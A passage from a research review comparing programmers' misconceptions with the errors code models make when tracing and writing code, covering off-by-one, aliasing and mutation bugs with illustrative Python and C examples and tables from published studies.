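Langhout and Aniche describe the 73 participants in the original C experiment as students, so we can't infer much about experts from any of these error rates. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) included professionals in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*. They asked 14 programmers to explain their reasoning while each predicted the output of eight short C programs. Five were master's students, four developed C++ applications for a living, and five were professionals who wrote a popular C++ library.

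The students gave 14 wrong answers out of 40, while the professionals gave three out of 72. Seven of the nine professionals made no mistakes. All the errors were on programs that contained one of the original 19 patterns, not on the clean versions.

Two professionals, each with more than 30 years' programming experience, made the three errors between them. One thought that `||` skips its right side when the left side is false, but it does so when the left side is true. The same person correctly worked out that `V1` was 2 and `V2` was 1, then reported them the wrong way round. The researchers put this down to inattention and suggested that the variable names might have caused it. The other professional thought that C rounds a decimal number when converting it to an integer, but C drops the fractional part. Two of the errors were therefore false beliefs and one was a slip. Three errors are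 too few to establish which kind is more common among experts, but they show that a false belief can last for decades.

Some false beliefs did not produce an error. One of the library authors thought that C gives `&&` ("and") and `||` ("or") the same priority and works from left to right, but C gives `&&` higher priority. He still got `0 && 1 || 2` right, because both rules make it true. His rule would give the wrong answer for `2 || 1 && 0`, which is true in C. Counting wrong answers therefore underestimates how many false beliefs professionals hold. Such beliefs may persist partly because programmers are not corrected when their code happens to work.

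On the other hand, these conditions probably produce fewer slips than ordinary work does. The participants read only a few lines at a time and knew they were being tested, while reviewers often have much more to read. The second part of the 2017 experiment, in which Gopstein and colleagues gave 43 people versions of four whole contest programs, comes closest to testing longer code. Participants were five times as likely to predict the entire output correctly when the researchers had removed the confusing patterns, and they gave up a quarter as often. However, they were still tracing code rather than reviewing it.

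None of the patterns shown to the professionals tested aliasing. The claim that working programmers misunderstand copying and shared references is therefore largely extrapolated from the advanced students, some of whom had already worked full time. It is only a reasonable guess that a minority of professionals share these students' beliefs.

### Boundary errors in working software

The evidence on boundary errors comes mainly from bugs that developers left in real code. *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues, 2021) describes one in Gson, Google's Java library for converting data to and from JSON, a common text format. The code checked `toFind.length() < limit` when it should have used `<=`. If the limit is 10, only a length of exactly 10 reveals the error, because both operators accept shorter lengths and reject longer ones.

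This short Python search function, written to illustrate the problem, has the same kind of mistake:

```python
def find(text, word):
    pos = 0
    while pos + len(word) < len(text):
        if text[pos:pos + len(word)] == word:
            return pos
        pos += 1
    return -1

print(find("a cat sat", "cat"))
print(find("a cat", "cat"))
```

The first call prints `2`, the correct position. The second should also print `2`, but it prints `-1`, meaning "not found". When `pos` reaches 2, the condition `2 + 3 < 5` is false, so the loop ends before checking the last three letters. The function works unless the word is at the end of the text, so a reviewer who tried a couple of ordinary examples would see nothing wrong.

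Sellik and colleagues collected 41 real off-by-one errors and their fixes from the 500 most popular Java projects on GitHub. They checked the errors with SpotBugs, PVS-Studio and IntelliJ IDEA's built-in analyser, three static analysis tools, which look for bugs without running the program. None of the tools found any of the errors.

The tools were versions from around 2019, so current ones may do better, but the underlying difficulty remains. A tool can recognise an index past the end of an array as an error in almost any program. The loop in `find` stays inside the text but stops too early. That is legal and would be correct in some other function, so choosing between `<` and `<=` requires knowing what `find` is for.

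Sellik and colleagues also trained neural networks on ordinary Java code and copies of it with an injected bug. The best network flagged 19 of the 41 real errors, but it flagged 15 of the 41 corrected versions too. On code from the payments company Adyen, it flagged 36 methods, none of which contained a bug.

The 41 errors show that boundary mistakes get into widely used software, but not how often. The researchers started with 1,571 changes to comparison operators and stopped checking them by hand when the work became too laborious. Their search would also have missed loops that start at the wrong position and errors that nobody had fixed.

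Some evidence suggests that professionals find loops hard. Langhout and Aniche describe an experiment by Ajami and colleagues in which 220 professional programmers interpreted short pieces of code. Code with `for` loops was much harder than code with `if` statements, and loops that counted down were harder than loops that counted up. The difficulty seems to come more from the effort of reading loops than from a false belief about where they end.

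Nobody asked the developers behind the 41 bugs what they had been thinking, but probably few of them misunderstood `<`, since a programmer who did would get boundaries wrong constantly and soon find out. They more likely miscounted, or misunderstood whether the limit itself was an allowed value. A reviewer who knows what `<` means can make the same mistake, because the line looks normal and the information needed to judge it may be in another part of the program.

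## Do code models hold these misconceptions when asked what a program does?

The simplest way to check a model for a misconception is to ask it the kind of tracing question that exposes the misconception in students. To do this, Batuhan Yeltekin and Bauer had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, write 60 questions, one multiple-choice and one true-or-false for each of the 30 Python misconceptions they found on progmiscon.org. Every question had a wrong answer that matched the misconception, like the `IndexError` option in the question about `and` and the empty list. The researchers checked the questions by hand and revised four.

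The table shows nine of the thirteen models tested. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers told the models to answer as if they had the misconception.

| Model | Closed questions correct (of 60) | Open questions correct (of 27) | Gave the misconception answer when told to |
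|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 60 | 27 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 25 | 95.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 26 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30b | 60 | 25 | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-coder 30b | 58 | 24 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14b | 57 | 22 | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14b | 58 | 24 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7b | 50 | 17 | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 7b | 50 | 20 | 53.4% |

All six Anthropic and OpenAI models got all 60 closed questions right. On the 27 questions that still made sense without their answer options, the six models missed two at most when the options were removed. The models are therefore unlikely to hold any of the 30 beliefs in a simple, stable form, because a student who held one would probably have missed at least one of the two questions written to detect it.

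The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models each missed ten questions, but their scores don't show which wrong options they chose. On a true-or-false question, the only wrong answer is the one that fits the misconception, so a model that guessed would appear to hold the misconception half the time.

The test was also easy. The programs were only a few lines long, and progmiscon.org publishes each misconception with its correction, so the models may well have been trained on the explanations. Claude also wrote the questions, and it may be no better at predicting models' mistakes than experts are at predicting students' mistakes.

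### Asking a model to be wrong

When told to answer as if it had the misconception, Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer on 58 of the 60 questions. Qwen3-coder did so on only 27, and gave the correct answer on 32. Yeltekin and Bauer read its reasoning and found that it started by assuming the misconception, then switched to solving the problem correctly. They suggest that training on large amounts of correct code makes coding models less likely to give wrong answers when told to. The 30-billion-parameter models fit this explanation, since the general-purpose Qwen3 followed the instruction almost twice as often as its coding version. But among the 7-billion-parameter models, the coding version followed it more often.

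A model's ability to answer as if it held a misconception is no evidence that it does hold it. Opus 5 answered the same 60 questions correctly when it wasn't asked to play the part. To play the part, it had to work out what a program would do under a false rule, as Lu and Krishnamurthi's misinterpreters do. Most of the larger models could also infer the misconception from an answer. Given a question and the answer the misconception would produce, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the right misconception from the list of 30 in 98.3% of cases.

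### What goes wrong in longer programs

Models make more mistakes when there is more to trace. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) on 427 Python programs from two standard collections of coding problems. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers can search the trace for the point where the model went wrong.

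Each program came with 12 inputs: five ordinary ones, five edge cases such as an empty list or a very large number, and two invalid ones that should cause an error. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. The four models together failed on about 6% of the ordinary inputs and 11% of the edge cases.

The researchers read the traces behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine categories. Their figures for ordinary inputs and edge cases add up to 1,400 errors.

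| Category | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | 48% | Works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | 9% | Treats positions 13 and 14 as the same element |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | 8% | Reaches "aaayyyaba" but answers "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 113 | 8% | Leaves out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Failing to verify a fact | 99 | 7% | Doesn't check whether 2639 is prime |
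| Misreading the input | 97 | 7% | Gets the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | 6% | Continues a loop that should have ended |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | 4% | Gives the wrong result for a hash function |
| Hallucination | 34 | 2% | Makes up large numbers instead of calculating them |

Very few of these errors look like the misconceptions in the student catalogues. A model that adds four small numbers wrongly doesn't have a false belief about addition, because it gets most other sums right. Skipping an update or miscopying a string is also much more like a slip than a false belief. The closest match is the category for built-in functions, which includes wrong assumptions about a function's default behaviour. It accounts for only 4% of the errors, and some of those have nothing to do with beliefs, such as failing to calculate an MD5 hash (a long scrambled code for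 a piece of data), which almost nobody could do by reading the program.

There is no category for aliasing, which could mean that these models rarely got it wrong or that programs written to solve contest problems seldom depend on it.

### Where the off-by-one answers come from

Off-by-one answers can come from at least three of the categories. A model may miscount a collection, which the researchers class as a computation error (Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100). It may also lose track of its position in a list, an indexing error, or misjudge whether a loop should run again, a control flow error.

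Indexing and control flow errors make up 15% of the total, but not all of them are off by one. Abdollahi and colleagues say miscounting often produces off-by-one errors, but they don't count those separately from other computation errors, so we can't tell how common off-by-one answers were overall.

One of the indexing errors could easily have come from a student:

```python
for i in range(-11, 0, -1):
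    print(i)
```

This loop prints nothing. The last number in the brackets is the step, which is negative, so the loop should count down from -11, but its stopping point, 0, is above the start. Claude predicted that a similar loop would produce -11, -10 and so on up to -1. It may have had a false belief about negative steps, or it may have missed the minus sign before the 1. A single trace can't distinguish these explanations, but asking about `range(1, 5, -1)` and a few other loops would help.

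A loop condition caused a similar mistake in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a function that collects numbers in a set called `arr` until it has `n` of them, then returns their sum. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```python
arr = {1}
while len(arr) < n:
    ...  # find another number and put it in the set
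```

The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder for the result when `n` is 1. The set already has one element, so the condition `1 < 1` is false, the loop never runs, and the function returns 1. The model answered 3, writing that because `n` is 1, the loop would run once and add 2 to the set. After the researchers told it only that the answer was incorrect, it worked out that `1 < 1` is false and answered 1. It could evidently apply the rule, so the first answer looks like a slip.

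### Giving the model a calculator

If a model mostly fails at calculation, giving it the correct results should help. Abdollahi and colleagues tried this on 439 of the computation errors. For each, they found the step where the model went wrong, wrote a short Python expression for the correct calculation, and ran it. They then gave the model the result and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to finish. This corrected 58% of the errors and left 181 uncorrected.

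A model with a calculator might fix fewer than 58% of its own mistakes, because the researchers had already found each mistake, which is often the hard part. But a coding agent could run the whole program and read off the answer, so the figure may underestimate what tools can do.

In the errors that remained, the wrong sum was only part of the problem. Some models failed to use the correct number they had been given, some mishandled a later loop or branch, and some made new mistakes.

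### The same program, run for longer

Comparing short and long runs of the same program helps to distinguish errors caused by a false belief about the language from errors caused by losing track of a value. A false belief should cause errors whenever the relevant line runs, while losing track of a value should become more likely as the run gets longer.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) compared models' predictions of program output on short and long inputs, using 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. In one case, a loop runs five times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models, which could not run code, also had to predict the values of several variables partway through the loop and just after it ended.

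| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27b, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

On the Python programs, the four models with high reasoning went from right to wrong 339 times when the input got longer, and from wrong to right only 26 times. The program itself didn't change, so a simple false belief about one of its lines would usually have caused an error on the shorter input too.

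Tiny error rates would be enough to cause such a drop. If a model makes a mistake with probability *e* on each round of a loop, and any mistake spoils the answer, its chance of being right after *n* rounds is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If the model made one mistake in every 5,000 rounds, it would be right 99.9% of the time after five rounds but only 82% of the time after 1,002.

This explanation is probably too simple. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce bigger numbers and require a longer answer. It might even run a line that the short input skipped, and so expose a false belief after all. The researchers added up how much data each program held at every step and found no evidence that this total predicted errors after adjusting for question type and model. They warn that the results don't isolate a failure to track state.

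GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the values inside the loop correctly 65.5% of the time when it could reason at length, and 7.8% of the time when it could barely reason. This suggests that many of its errors came from losing track of the values rather than from having the rule wrong, since working on paper helps a person with the first problem but does little for the second.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

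Counting wrong answers can miss faulty reasoning, as it did with the C++ library author who misunderstood `&&` and `||` but still got the right result. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska checked whether models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Experts read the explanations behind correct predictions on 479 contest programs and judged whether each explanation described the program's steps accurately. They did not know which model had written each explanation.

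| Model | Correct predictions | Share of these with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The problem was serious in the small, older models and almost absent in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Those two came out after the contest programs were public, so the programs may have been in their training data. Even so, current models do not usually get short tracing questions right by luck.

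In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five recent models the harder task of judging whether two programs always produce the same result. Every model was right on at least 66% of the pairs, but all 200 pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore also asked for proofs that software could check. Without feedback, 36% to 94% of the proofs passed, depending on the model.

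One pair of programs drew the same image but reset two variables at different points. The much simpler programs below illustrate the difficulty.

```python
total = 0
x = 0
for n in [5, 7]:
    x = x + n
    total = total + x
    x = 0
print(total)
```

```python
total = 0
x = 0
for n in [5, 7]:
    x = 0
    x = x + n
    total = total + x
print(total)
```

Both programs print `12`, but when the second round begins, `x` is 0 in the first program and 5 in the second program, which hasn't reset it yet. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the original pair equivalent, but said in its explanation that the corresponding variables were equal at the start of every round. In the next step, it described the different reset points that make this false.

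Opus 5.5 got the effect of each line right but was wrong about which values the variables held at a particular moment. When Wang and colleagues asked for a proof in their checkable format, it eventually produced one that treated the period between resets as a separate case. Feedback from the checker raised the share of accepted proofs across all five models from 56.4% to 80%.

### Aliasing and changing data in security analysis

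Security analysis gives aliasing a much harder test than four-line puzzles do. In C, a program must release memory when it has finished with it, and using that memory afterwards is a serious bug. Two names for the same memory make the bug easy to miss:

```c
q = p;
free(p);
printf("%s", q);
```

Here `p` and `q` are pointers, which hold the address of some data. After the first line they hold the same address, so releasing the memory through `p` also makes `q` unsafe to use. A model that marks `p` as released but still treats `q` as valid has made an aliasing error.

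In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had six models look for this and four similar kinds of bug. The models had to record which names referred to the same memory, what each operation did to it, and in what order. Three other models then listed the errors in 3,000 of these records. About 3% of the listed errors were aliasing errors, 10% were wrong changes of state, such as marking memory as released when it wasn't, and 24% were missing steps.

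The 3% figure is shaky, as it varied from about 1% to 5% depending on which model did the judging. When the researchers planted aliasing errors in some records, the judges detected between 17% and 100% of them, depending on the judge and the kind of bug. Aliasing errors may therefore be more common than measured, although missing steps would probably still outnumber them.

An automatic check found wrong state changes in 39% of the records with the right verdict and 39% of those with the wrong one, so a right verdict was not a sign of better tracking. The check had caught every planted error of this type and raised few false alarms. Some of the errors may still have come from the unfamiliar format, since a model could understand the code but fill in the record incorrectly.

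In one example, a function removes an entry from a cache, releases its memory, and then mistakenly uses the entry's name in a log message. A model correctly reported that the program used released memory, but identified an earlier line as the bug. It treated a function called `cache_remove` as releasing the entry's memory, as an outdated comment suggested, but that function only removes the entry from an index. A programmer who relied on this explanation might change the wrong line.

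*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes two false alarms. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed that a function had received a pointer to data that its caller was responsible for. In the other, a model mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory, which is what `new` means in C++. Students also guess what code does from the names in it.

There is some evidence on mutation inside expressions, though from much weaker models. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a small edit to a program changed its behaviour. They examined 129 mistakes, mostly by small models trained specially for the task. In 37, the model mishandled `++` or `--`. In 33, it misjudged the difference between comparisons such as `>=` and `==`, and in 32 it ignored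 something earlier lines had established about a variable.

Unlike the Java students, the models had no special trouble with `++` and `--`. Their error rate on edits that insert these operators was about 6%, the same as on the whole test. The 37 mistakes seem to fit the research on atoms of confusion, in which people also struggled with `++`, but these edits were also the most common type in the test.

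### Signs of a stable belief

A model with a stable false belief should make the same mistake when irrelevant details of the program change, but models often don't. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed `arr` in the function above to the meaningless `eAJMfVcq`. SemCoder, another coding model, had answered the original question correctly but got the renamed version wrong. A variable's name doesn't affect what `<` means, so a false belief about `<` can't explain the change.

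The paper also reports drops of up to 70 percentage points after other rewrites that leave a program's behaviour the same, but these are hard to interpret. After the most damaging rewrite, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, regardless of how high that score was. The most likely reason is that the rewrite could be applied to only some of the programs and the others were counted as failures. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) provides better evidence that predictions generally get a little worse when researchers alter inputs or rewrite programs, and substantially worse for GPT-5.2.

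Other errors do repeat. Hu and colleagues gave the models pairs of functions, each consisting of a buggy version and a fixed one. In 32.3% of the pairs, a model's two records failed exactly the same checks. Random slips would be less consistent, but the functions in a pair are nearly identical, so the result doesn't show that a model would repeat the error on a different program.

The clearest case of something like a stable belief comes from changing the language itself. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the rules of a small language and asked for the final values of variables. Reasoning step by step, Qwen2.5 32b got 89% of the values right under the usual rules, but only 39% when the researchers swapped the meanings of the operators. Disguising the operators with unfamiliar notation lowered the score much less, to 78%. When the meanings were swapped,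 the model seems to have kept applying the ones it had learned from ordinary code, much as a programmer who knows Swift might expect Python to copy a list on assignment.

Newer models may be better at following new rules instead of familiar ones. Wang and colleagues used two invented languages with unfamiliar symbols, one of which also reversed the conditions of loops and `if` statements. Qwen3.8 27b, a smaller model than the one in the earlier study, correctly predicted the outputs of both programs in over 90% of the pairs.

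These habits are also mostly harmless in Python or C, where the learned rule is correct. On ordinary code, the leading models' failures look much more like errors in tracking state than like the false beliefs catalogued in students. The models can apply the rule that two names can refer to the same list, but in a long program they may misidentify which names do, or what the list contains at a given point. The main exception is that they tend to follow a name or comment over the code itself, which can produce a confident and repeatable mistake about a particular program.

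That conclusion is better supported for the 30 catalogued beliefs than for aliasing and boundaries in long programs, where researchers have mostly classified errors one at a time. A better test would be to give a model many longer programs that depend on the same rule, then check whether its wrong answers match a misinterpreter's. If they did, the model would have a misconception that short questions did not reveal.

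## What errors do models make when they write code?

A model that answers every aliasing puzzle correctly can still write an aliasing bug. When it writes a function, it has to detect without being prompted that two names will share a list, or that a loop should stop one step earlier. High scores on tracing questions are only weak evidence about the code that models write, as they are for students.

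Researchers usually study model-written code by giving models programming tasks, running tests on the results and sorting the failures into categories. Few of them chose their categories with aliasing, mutation or boundary errors in mind, so most bugs of these kinds are counted under broader labels.

### The catalogues of 2024

Two catalogues from 2024 cover models that are now very old. The first, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024), examined 333 faulty Python functions written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub Copilot at the time. The tasks came from open-source projects. Two researchers labelled each function independently and settled on ten bug patterns.

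| Pattern | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 20.8% | Returns one letter of an alphabet instead of writing a number in that alphabet |
| Missing corner case | 15.3% | Checks whether an address is the local machine but forgets the machine's own name |
| Silly mistake | 9.6% | Does the same thing in both branches of an `if` |
| Hallucinated object | 9.6% | Calls a function that does not exist |
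| Incomplete generation | 9.6% | Stops partway through the function |
| Wrong attribute | 8.6% | Reads a property that the object does not have |
| Non-prompted consideration | 8.1% | Sorts the results when nobody asked for that |
| Prompt-biased code | 6.5% | Handles only shapes with four corners, like the one in the prompt |
| Syntax error | 6.1% | Leaves out a closing bracket |
| Wrong input type | 5.9% | Asks for the minimum of a list of classes |

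Failures to handle corner cases (unusual inputs that need special treatment) made up 23.5% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three models, but only 5.6% for CodeGen. CodeGen's most common problem was misinterpreting the task. The percentages are shares of labels rather than functions because more than a third of the functions had several labels.

The other catalogue, *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), covers 557 incorrect solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Four small models (CodeGen, InCoder, SantaCoder and StarCoder) wrote 497 of them, GPT-3.5 wrote 42 and GPT-4 wrote 18, so the totals mostly describe models that few people would now choose for programming.

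Most of the incorrect solutions ran without an error message, and 19 of them even passed all the tests. GPT-3.5 wrote one of these, a function that converts a number to another base, slightly rewritten here:

```python
def change_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits
```

It works for every positive number. But `change_base(0, 2)` returns an empty string instead of `"0"`, because the loop never runs.

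### Crashes and silent errors

The largest study of errors in model-written code, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed during testing. Seven models, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-mini, wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. The study excluded programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, because those errors are harder to classify. A crash comes with a diagnosis, but explaining a wrong output requires working out what the program was supposed to do.

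Reviewers most need to catch wrong outputs, because a program that runs and returns a plausible wrong answer looks finished. Code that doesn't compile can't run, so the author or a coding agent will normally fix it before review. In C++, 57% of the compile errors were missing imports, which take one line to fix. A crash is also hard to overlook once a test triggers it.

Whether a mistake causes a crash depends partly on the language. The table shows the runtime errors that the models made with the standard prompt.

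| Language | Runtime errors | Out of bounds | Numeric overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 1,616 | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| C | 2,955 | 51.1% | 4.9% |
| Java | 4,051 | 45.5% | 5.4% |
| Rust | 5,700 | 28.1% | 44.0% |

A numeric overflow occurs when a result is too large for its number type. The models solved the same problems in all four languages, so Rust probably had ten times as many recorded overflows as Java because it detects more of them. In debug mode, Rust checks for overflow and stops the program, while the other three languages usually continue with a wrong number.

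Boundary errors can be silent too. Nogueira and colleagues describe a Java program that fills in an array called `dp`, using the values one and two positions back to calculate each new one. The loop starts at position 1, so it tries to read position -1, and Java stops with an error. Here is a similar mistake in Python, in a function that counts the ways to climb `n` stairs in steps of one or two:

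```python
def ways(n):
    dp = [1] * (n + 1)
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        dp[i] = dp[i - 1] + dp[i - 2]
    return dp[n]

print(ways(4))
```

The code prints `8`, but the correct answer is 5. In Python, `dp[-1]` means the last element of the list, so the first round of the loop adds a number from the wrong end without crashing. The loop should start at 2.

Fixing a crash doesn't necessarily make a program correct. After the models received feedback on their failed programs and revised them, between 4% and 10% of the programs with runtime errors, depending on the error type, passed every test. Another 20% to 34% ran but gave wrong output, so the revision had replaced an obvious error with one that only a well-chosen test would reveal. Stronger models with more attempts would do better, but any agent that edits code until the error message disappears runs the same risk.

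### How the mix has changed

More recent models rarely make the most basic coding errors. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on writing Python classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it. The models received an outline naming the functions and, in most conditions, some description of what the functions should do. Their code had pass rates of 84% to 89% on tasks invented for a benchmark, but only 25% to 34% on 400 classes from real projects.

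None of the 25,705 errors was a syntax error. On the invented tasks, 72% of the errors were wrong values, meaning the code ran but a test got an unexpected result. On the real classes, wrong values made up only 5% of the errors in the older projects and 18% in the newer ones, and the most common error was using a property or function that an object did not have.

That difference probably comes more from missing information than from poor logic. The models could not see the rest of the project, so they had to guess some names that an agent could look up. The low share of wrong values is also misleading, because code that crashes on a missing name never reaches the test that might expose a wrong value.

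As basic errors disappear, logic errors can make up a larger share of all errors even while their number falls. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 14b left out a necessary import from its C++ programs 1,331 times, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b did so once. The larger model also had 55 out-of-bounds crashes in Java, compared with 460 for the smaller one. Those crashes still made up 42% of its Java crashes, close to the smaller model's 50%.

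### Agents on real GitHub issues

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how coding agents fail in existing projects. The study tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 issues from open-source Python projects, each a bug report or a request for a change. The models could search and edit the project and run code, and each tried every issue three times.

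Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed the project's tests. The researchers compared each failed attempt with the human fix and looked for the earliest mistake that explained the failure.

| Stage | Failures | Share | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and logic | 90 | 37% | Fixes only part of the problem |
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% | Follows a mistaken suggestion in the issue |
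| Final tests | 61 | 25% | Breaks something else, or a test rejects a reasonable fix |
| Finding the right code | 17 | 7% | Misses a related file |
| Making the edit | 4 | 2% | Doesn't notice that an editing command changed nothing |

The most common problem in the first row was incomplete logic, where the agent edited the right code but missed an edge case or an invariant (a condition that should always hold).

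In one issue, Astropy, a library for astronomers, could not write certain tables with extra header rows. Claude fixed the code that writes tables, but the code that reads them still started reading data at a fixed line, so it treated one of the new headers as data and crashed. The fix broke the invariant that the library should be able to read back any table it writes, which a test of writing alone would not have shown. This is also a kind of boundary error, since the code starts reading data too early in the file, but the study counts it as a partial fix.

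Claude missed an edge case in another Astropy issue. The library was wrongly converting low-precision decimal numbers to a higher precision. Claude's fix converted everything except decimal and complex numbers, which turned lists of true and false values into decimals. The human fix converted only whole numbers.

The overall failure rate of 27% is somewhat too high, because in 40 of the 243 failures the tests required a particular format or something else that the issue had not mentioned. For example, Gemini passed an option to Python as two arguments, `-X` and `utf8`, which works, but the test accepted only `-Xutf8`. Without these 40 failures, the rate would be 23%. Some of them are debatable, though. One issue mentioned only a `TypeError`, while the test also required the code to handle a `ValueError`, which a careful developer might have anticipated.

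Newer models have since replaced all three and presumably fail less often, so where the agents failed is more useful to know than how often. They usually found the right code and edited it, but often missed something the issue did not spell out.

Model-written bugs are much harder to study in everyday software, because projects seldom record who or what wrote each line. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used software that guesses whether a model wrote a piece of code. The software attributed to models 10.8% of the known bugs from one source and 5.6% from another. I give these figures little weight because the same method suggested that model-written code became less common between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to believe given how quickly programmers adopted code models.

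### Boundary errors

Boundary errors are the easiest of the three kinds to find in the published counts, because some of them cause crashes. Across the four languages in the table above, 5,928 of the 14,322 runtime errors (41%) were out-of-bounds errors. The share rose from 36% on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest.

The share of out-of-bounds errors differs from the share of off-by-one errors, because an index can be out of range by thousands and a loop that stops one step early never goes out of range. Some of the labels are also wrong. Nogueira and colleagues classified the errors with GPT-4.1-mini, which tended to choose "out of bounds" when a crash gave little information. In a sample of C++ errors that people had labelled by hand, 22% of its out-of-bounds labels were incorrect.

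The errors also depend heavily on the type of task. Only 38 of the 25,705 errors (0.15%) in Rahman and colleagues' study were index errors. Contest problems use arrays far more than many ordinary classes do. Python also accepts some incorrect indexes, as the stairs example shows. An older study of 4,066 programs written by ChatGPT, summarised in *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), found that illegal indexes and mismatched types were the most common semantic errors.

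Boundary errors that don't cause a crash are mostly impossible to count. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, including work published up to June 2026, and sorted the bugs into six categories with 14 subcategories, none of them specifically for boundary errors. Functional bugs, in which a program gives the wrong output or does the wrong thing, appeared in 83% of the studies. A study that mentions one such bug counts as much toward that figure as a study that found thousands, so the figure doesn't show what share of bugs are functional.

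*Active-SWE* (2026), a test of how well agents fix bugs that nobody has reported, groups off-by-one errors with mistakes in arithmetic, precision and operator precedence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues include incorrect loop boundaries among "loop errors", along with other mistakes in handling loop variables. One of their examples is this function by GPT-3.5, shown here with different variable names:

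```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for pos in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[pos] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[pos]
    return total
```

The task is to add up the odd numbers in even positions. For `[5, 8, 7, 1]` the answer should be 12, because 5 is at position 0 and 7 is at position 2. The function starts at position 1 instead, so it checks 8 and 1 and returns 1.

A person who counts positions from 1 would write the same loop. GPT-3.5 may have treated Python lists as starting at 1, or it may have taken "even positions" to mean the second and fourth items, as in everyday speech, although the examples in the task rule out that reading. The label "loop error" describes only where the mistake is, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

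Models can also get an index wrong even when told which one to use. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), GPT-4o had to repair a function that removed an item from a queue but sometimes returned the wrong one. The instructions said the correct item was at index `p`, but GPT-4o changed how `p` was calculated, so the function still used the wrong index.

### Mutation errors

None of the larger studies above has a category for changing data in place by mistake, and their results offer no way to estimate how common it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do print an example, though they use it to illustrate something else. CodeGen wrote this function to find the second-smallest number in a list:

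```python
def next_smallest(lst):
    if len(lst) < 2:
        return None
    lst.sort()
    return lst[1]

scores = [70, 95, 80]
print(next_smallest(scores))
print(scores)
```

The last three lines, added for this report, show the effect on the caller. The first `print` gives `80`, which is correct. The second gives `[70, 80, 95]`, because `lst.sort()` rearranges the original list. If a separate list held the students' names in the same order as their scores, the names and scores would no longer match.

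The researchers classify the function under "missing code block", and it does lack a step to skip repeated values. It returns 1 for `[1, 1]` when it should return `None`. The function also changes the input list, which the reference solution avoids by using `sorted(lst)` to make a new list.

The task doesn't say that the function must leave the list alone, so the sorting is a bug only if the rest of the program uses the original order again. Mutation errors are therefore hard to count in short, isolated tasks, where there is no other code for the change to affect.

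### Aliasing errors

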